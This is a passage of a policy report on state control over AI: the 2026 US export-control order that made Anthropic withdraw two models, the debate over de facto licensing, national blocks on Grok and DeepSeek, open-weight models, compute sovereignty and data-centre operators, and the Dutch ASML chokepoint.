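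Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June a second letter let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls after a review. Users began to regain access on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

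The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly uses such letters for chip sales to China but had never sent one this broad. Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation lets it require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

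Neither power clearly fits. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries is an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. A harder problem is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay there. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw.

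Commerce could argue instead that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology, but that would justify a total ban only if Anthropic's filters didn't work. Or it could treat any remote use of a model as an export, but it said the opposite about cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Chinese companies that rent chips abroad have benefited from the same gap. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

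### Was it licensing?

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Some in the AI industry had feared that the scheme would turn into compulsory licensing. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Sacks took those fears to the president in May and helped to delay the order. The drafters had already tried to address them. Both the May draft and the signed order state that they authorise no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

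Critics from different political camps think licensing arrived anyway. R Street, a free-market think tank, described the directive as the preclearance that the order had ruled out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He adds that Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and he argues that OpenAI's consent means little because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

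OpenAI, however, had received no order. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the Anthropic letter, as a response to two models' offensive abilities rather than a claim over AI models in general. Conner himself allows that the action may have been legitimate, and Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statute.

For eighteen days, though, Anthropic did need a licence to serve foreigners, and in practice to serve anybody. "Licensing" is a fair word for that, and a more accurate one than "voluntary" for how the GPT-5.6 arrangement worked. But the procedure that usually goes with a licence was missing, such as a published standard that a company can try to meet. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, in August. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026)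 reports that the framework was still unreleased in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) had warned before the directive that Trump's order rested on broad executive discretion and sidestepped ordinary rulemaking.

That discretion matters more because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the June letter, but without published criteria the company would find it hard to rule that out.

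### Services that reach users

A government with no large AI developer at home can still put pressure on the firms that bring the service to its citizens, as Singapore could in Goldsmith's bookseller example. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia followed a day later. X, the social network on which Grok runs, then said that it would stop Grok from undressing photographs of real people, and that it would block certain other images only in countries where they were illegal. X was now using geo-identification much as the French judge had wanted Yahoo to. Both governments restored access within weeks. Their blocks were not solely responsible for X's changes, since regulators elsewhere, including Britain's, were pressing X at the same time.

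South Korea used app stores as a chokepoint. In February 2025 its privacy regulator raised concerns about how the Chinese developer DeepSeek handled personal data, and the company suspended new downloads of its app there. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website still worked. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. The suspension seems to have worked because DeepSeek wanted new Korean users.

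The payment system is also a chokepoint, but the best-known AI case involved no government order. Civitai, a website where people share image-making models, lost its card processor in May 2025 because the processor was uneasy about AI-generated sexual content. Civitai had already tightened its rules to keep the card companies happy. It stayed online and looked for other ways to take payments. The case shows how much pressure a payment firm can exert, and a government could presumably use that pressure, as American officials did against online cigarette sellers.

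### Published weights

All these methods work on a company that still controls its model or wants customers. An open-weight model's trained weights are published, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards with a little more training. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable because every copy the public used ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same letter would have had almost no effect.

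Controlling published AI weights resembles controlling file sharing after Napster, when there was no longer a central directory to shut down. A government can order the main hosting sites to delete a model, as record companies went after the firms that distributed file-sharing software. Most casual users will then give up, but others will pass copies around. The Biden administration's rule on exporting AI weights, issued in January 2025 and later abandoned, exempted published weights.

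Any computer can play a song, but a large model needs far more powerful hardware to run. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model takes nine chips. Serving it to thousands of people takes many more. Most organisations would rent that hardware from a cloud company, which a government can coerce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore thinks export controls can still work on published models, but only at the right chokepoints.

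Hardware is a weaker barrier than it appears from these numbers, because compressed versions of large models need much less of it, and small models run on a laptop. It also doesn't stop a state or a rich criminal group that has its own chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) conclude that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls.

A ban on American developers publishing the weights of future models would take effect before copies exist. But an essay in Just Security argues that this would push users towards Chinese models and probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress. A ban might also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way.

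### Kerr's four factors applied to AI

Kerr meant his four factors for internet laws and did not discuss AI models, so the comparison in the table below is this report's own analysis.

| | Duty on a large developer | Chip export ban | Ban on an already published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | One company with staff and assets at home | A few manufacturers, and many resellers and cloud customers abroad | Hosting sites, cloud companies and everyone with a copy |
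| Compliance needed | Near total, but from one company | Enough to keep a rival short of chips | Depends on the harm: most users for some, every user for others |
| Technical contest | Favours the state while the weights stay secret | Favours the state for now; Huawei is improving | Favours the user |
| Cost of enforcement | Little money, potentially high political cost | High and continuing | Low for hosting sites, very high for private copies |

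The duty on a developer does best on the first factor. Anthropic obeyed within hours because it had so much to lose in the United States. But this removed two models, not necessarily the abilities that worried the government. If GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, a hacker could simply switch to it, and the duty would have to cover every developer with models that capable, including foreign ones. The letter took Commerce almost no effort to send, but it cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

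The targets of a chip ban are harder to pressure, because a reseller in a third country may have little to lose in America. But a chip ban can fail more often and still work. If a country wants a million chips and smugglers bring in 100,000, it is still 900,000 short. Rented computing capacity is a more serious problem than smuggling, since one contract can supply as much as thousands of smuggled shipments. The ban delays the buyer, and the value of that delay depends on how quickly Huawei improves and what the government does in the meantime.

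Whether a government can control a published model depends mostly on what it wants to prevent. To stop companies from building products on the model, officials can threaten hosting sites and cloud companies, and a ban could work about as well as the campaign against file sharing did. But a ban may not keep the model from someone planning a cyberattack if even one copy survives and that person can find the hardware to run it. To prevent that, a government would have to act before publication, while one company still holds the only copy.

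## Does hosting AI on national soil make a country sovereign over it?

Goldsmith and Wu's argument is about a government's power to forbid. France wanted to stop people in France from seeing auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and Indonesia wanted Grok to stop undressing people in photographs. Each government got much of what it wanted by pressuring a company. Many governments now also want a dependable supply of AI, which is hard to get that way. Indonesia can block an American chatbot in a day, but it can't force an American company to serve Indonesians. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access to them, even in countries friendly to the United States.

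Governments usually call a secure supply "sovereign AI", but definitions vary. Nvidia, the chipmaker, defines it as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, according to Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) define it as a range of strategies that help a country make its own decisions about AI without producing everything itself. They trace the idea back to the internet and quote Goldsmith and Wu's remark that territorial government is "a persistent fact of human history".

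A stricter test of sovereignty is whether a state can govern and keep using important AI systems under its own law, without another state's permission. A country that fills a data center with American chips could nearly meet Nvidia's definition and still fail this test.

### Where the chips are

The most obvious way for a country to secure AI is to have the chips on its own soil. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where the chips were in October 2023. They checked the websites and customer menus of six cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Each company groups its data centres into regions, and customers choose the region where their work runs. The researchers noted which Nvidia chips each region offered.

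They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered chips suitable for AI, with 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine regions had the H100, then the most powerful chip. Eight of them were American and the ninth was in the Netherlands. Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the other countries into three groups:

- The "Compute North" was 15 countries with H100s or the older A100s, which are good enough for training large models. India was the only one outside the Global North.
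- The "Compute South" was 13 countries that had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running finished models.
- The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else.

They argue that a northern country could insist on auditing a model before anyone trains it there, while a southern one could mostly decide which finished models run locally. The power to audit is probably weaker than it sounds. Experts told them that developers can usually move training to American regions with little loss of performance, so a strict country might lose the business.

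The census counts regions rather than chips, because the companies keep their chip numbers secret. It leaves out Google's own AI chips, as well as private and government machines. Finland is in the Desert, although it hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 chips from the American company AMD. The United Arab Emirates is also in the Desert, but has since agreed to host a multi-gigawatt AI campus.

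Lehdonvirta and colleagues also admit that they ignored the cloud companies' nationality. All six are American or Chinese, so a foreign company operated every region they found outside those two countries.

### Two governments with a hold on one building

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied how common foreign operators are. They searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries with an AI tool and checked the results by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these were large and made up 48% of the investment. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of total investment, and those operated by other countries' own companies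 made up 11%.

These figures are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, which few owners publish, and because public information on China's data centres is poor. Richardson and colleagues also couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the investment. The American share would stay at 48% if none of that investment had an American operator and rise to 84% if all of it did.

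The nationality of a data centre's operator matters because, under international law, a state may regulate both what happens on its soil (the territorial principle) and what its citizens and companies do anywhere (the nationality principle). If Microsoft runs a data centre in Kenya, Kenya can inspect the building or cut off its power, but the United States can give orders to Microsoft's headquarters, and engineers there could carry out many of them remotely. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can already demand data that an American company holds, whichever country the server is in.

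In the Yahoo case, France used the assets of a French subsidiary to influence an American website. The United States can do the reverse, using an American parent company to influence a data centre abroad. The nationality principle gives the United States a legal claim over the company, but its power to enforce that claim comes from the staff and money the company has in the United States.

Richardson and colleagues warn that a legal claim is not the same as control, so their largest number needs careful reading. They take an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States and add 48% of the rest:

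0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The United States may therefore have some legal claim over about 76% of the world's capacity. How much of that it could command depends on whether the companies cooperate and what the host countries do.

If the two governments gave contradictory orders, the host state could keep the building and the chips, while the operator's home state could cut off software updates, technical support and access to models. Each government could probably halt the service but could not easily keep it running against the other's wishes.

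The Emirates accepted such an arrangement in 2024. Tanner and colleagues report that G42, an Emirati company close to the state, owns the physical infrastructure in its partnership with Microsoft, but Microsoft operates it. The two companies also signed a security and compliance agreement, drawn up in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Even if a local operator replaced Microsoft, the United States would still have leverage because it can restrict exports of American-designed chips, which Richardson and colleagues found in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

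### Are companies or governments in charge?

Weymouth (2025), a political economist who cites Goldsmith and Wu's book among earlier work on digital sovereignty, argues in *Digital Disintegration* that the main threat to states comes from companies. He calls the leading AI firms "digital warlords" and thinks they operate outside both domestic regulation and international oversight. Nvidia supplies 92% of the AI chips in data centres, and most AI developers write their software for its programming system, CUDA, so Nvidia's decisions about CUDA work like rules that no government made.

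Weymouth thinks governments respond by forming "techno-blocs", in which they bargain with firms and with one another for access. In 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates agreed to adopt American security standards and offered money and cheap energy in return for Nvidia's chips.

This description fits most governments, but not Washington. Anthropic is one of the companies Weymouth names, and it obeyed the Commerce Department's letter within hours. The United States can clearly control the leading American firms, though Kenya or even France may not be able to.

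When a network runs through a few central points, a state that controls those points can use them to spy on or coerce everyone who depends on the network. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence". *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025) gives the example of internet traffic between Brazil and Europe. Most of it used to pass through cable landing points in the United States, where the National Security Agency collected it with the help of American telecoms companies.

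Komaitis (2026) argues in *The Open Internet Was Always American. Now It's a Weapon* that allies tolerated this dependence as long as they expected American restraint. He says they now practise "anticipatory sovereignty", which means reducing their dependence before anyone uses it against them. Komaitis published this on 4 June 2026, eight days before the letter to Anthropic. He adds that Washington encourages its partners' AI sovereignty when it means buying American technology instead of Chinese, but opposes it when it means rules that weaken American companies.

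Tanner and colleagues doubt that more than a few countries can escape dependence altogether. AI needs inputs such as minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and skilled people, and the supply of many of these is concentrated in a few countries. Even the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and on China for rare earths. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out what it depends on at each stage, finds several suppliers where it can, and insists on technical standards that let it switch between them.

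Brookings receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would all lose business if countries seriously tried to become self-sufficient. It says donors don't influence its findings, and the evidence that self-sufficiency is impractical is strong. The remedy of using several suppliers is less convincing, because it doesn't help much if one government can give orders to all of them. A ministry that can switch between Amazon, Microsoft and Google has some protection against a price rise or a technical failure, but very little against an order from the US government.

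Yew and colleagues are more suspicious of the suppliers. They compare the companies now selling "sovereign" clouds and "AI factories" with the Western oil companies that worked in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and promised to modernise the country, much as Nvidia does now. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered disputes over royalties with complicated formulas, which kept the discussion away from who should control the oil. In the 1970s, new contracts gave producing countries more formal ownership and control, but governments that couldn't examine what the companies were doing still had little more than "token authority" over them.

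G42's ownership of infrastructure that Microsoft operates looks rather similar, but the comparison is weaker on bargaining power. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies needed what was under Saudi soil, whereas AI companies bring the most valuable part with them. A government that nationalised an oilfield still had the oil, but if it seized a data centre, the chips would become outdated within years and it would have no supplier to replace them.

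### What can dependent states do?

Ortiz Freuler describes six strategies that states have used on internet chokepoints:

- build a way round the chokepoint, as Brazil did with a cable straight to Europe;
- neutralise it with a shared system, as India did with a network that connects buyers and sellers on rival shopping platforms;
- break it up by law, as the European Union did when it made Apple allow apps from outside its own store;
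- spread out its governance, as the United States did with ICANN;
- secretly exploit it, as the United States did with the cable landing points;
- split off a smaller local part, as many countries do when they require companies to store data at home.

Most states can't use several of these approaches. Secret exploitation requires cooperation from companies at chokepoints, and breaking up a foreign company's chokepoint requires a market as valuable as Europe's. India's approach resembles Tanner and colleagues' advice on switching suppliers, and would have the same weakness if all the suppliers were American.

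Building data centres locally, like storing data at home, gives the host government something valuable to threaten and keeps machines within reach of local courts. But it doesn't stop the United States from giving orders to an American operator. Amazon and Microsoft offer "sovereign" services that keep European customers' data in Europe, yet both companies remain subject to American orders. According to Yew and colleagues, France's digital minister called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing" in 2025. Germany is trying a stronger version, in which the German company SAP hosts OpenAI's technology for public services, but Washington could presumably still order OpenAI to withdraw its models.

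A country can avoid that risk by having its own model. Singapore's government has put about $52 million into SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, partly to avoid what its makers see as a "West Coast American bias". South Korea had a similar motive after GPT-4 described the islands of Dokdo as disputed between Korea and Japan, which contradicts the Korean government's position.

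Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so Singapore has made several versions of SEA-LION by further training foreign open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon models itself, though on American chips, and adapted some versions of its Arabic model, Jais, from Llama.

Since nobody can recall published weights, Singapore can keep using the models it has even if Google or the US government later objects. But it has no protection if Google stops publishing new ones, and its own models would then fall behind. Further training may also leave some of the original developer's choices in the model. This matters more as Chinese models spread, because China requires developers to filter political content. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models,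 against 15.8% for American ones.

Countries can also pool their compute, which lets them afford machines that few could buy alone. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips for training leading models, at an estimated public and private cost of €20 billion. If European organisations run them, no American operator will have power over them. Dependence on American chips is harder to avoid. Tanner and colleagues count EU countries among the leaders at every stage of AI except chips, and even LUMI, which avoids Nvidia, depends on AMD. Sharing also creates disputes over where to build, and Tanner and colleagues urge the EU not to spread its machines across every member state.

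After Edward Snowden revealed American spying, Brazil sped up work on a cable to Europe, which gave its traffic a route that avoided the American landing points. During the same years, however, American companies became more dominant in online platforms and data storage. Ortiz Freuler suggests that American control may have moved from the cables to those services. Similarly, a country that replaces its foreign cloud operator may find that its chip supplier has become the main problem.

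### The Dutch case

A country can try to make others depend on it instead of reducing its own dependence. The best example is the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has suggested an "ASML strategy" for other countries.

*Challenges to Chokepoints* examines how much influence ASML gives the Dutch. Dylan, who signs the essay with only a first name and previously led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former Dutch and American officials and studied negotiations over ASML's older DUV immersion machines. The United States wanted the Dutch to stop selling the better models to China. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 and imposed controls that June, but gave ASML licences to continue some shipments until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in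 2022 to 29% in 2023.

Dylan found that the two governments had agreed the timetable for the delay in advance, and that the Dutch revoked some licences after the Americans complained about the number of shipments. This suggests the delay was less of a Dutch success than it looks. In October 2023 the United States went further and claimed authority over less advanced ASML machines that contained any American parts. The Dutch changed their own rules to match in September 2024.

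Washington could have used an even stronger rule from the start that covers foreign goods made with American technology. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Washington held back mainly because President Biden wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily, and none of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. ASML makes its EUV machines under an American licence, with a light source built in San Diego, so a Dutch threat to cut off supplies would have endangered ASML.

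Dylan concludes that a chokepoint gives a smaller state real influence only under three conditions. The stronger state must have no easy substitute, it must lose more than the smaller state if supplies stop, and the smaller state must be able to survive retaliation. Only the first condition clearly holds for ASML.

Former American officials have an obvious reason to deny that a small ally worried them. The negotiations were also about Dutch sales to China, not Dutch access to AI, and about a type of machine that Nikon makes too. But few countries have anything as hard to replace as ASML, and the Dutch still had to adopt controls sooner than they would have by themselves. They escaped harsher treatment largely because of Biden's attitude to allies. Tanner and colleagues note that his successor's administration has threatened European allies with tariffs and even military force over Greenland.
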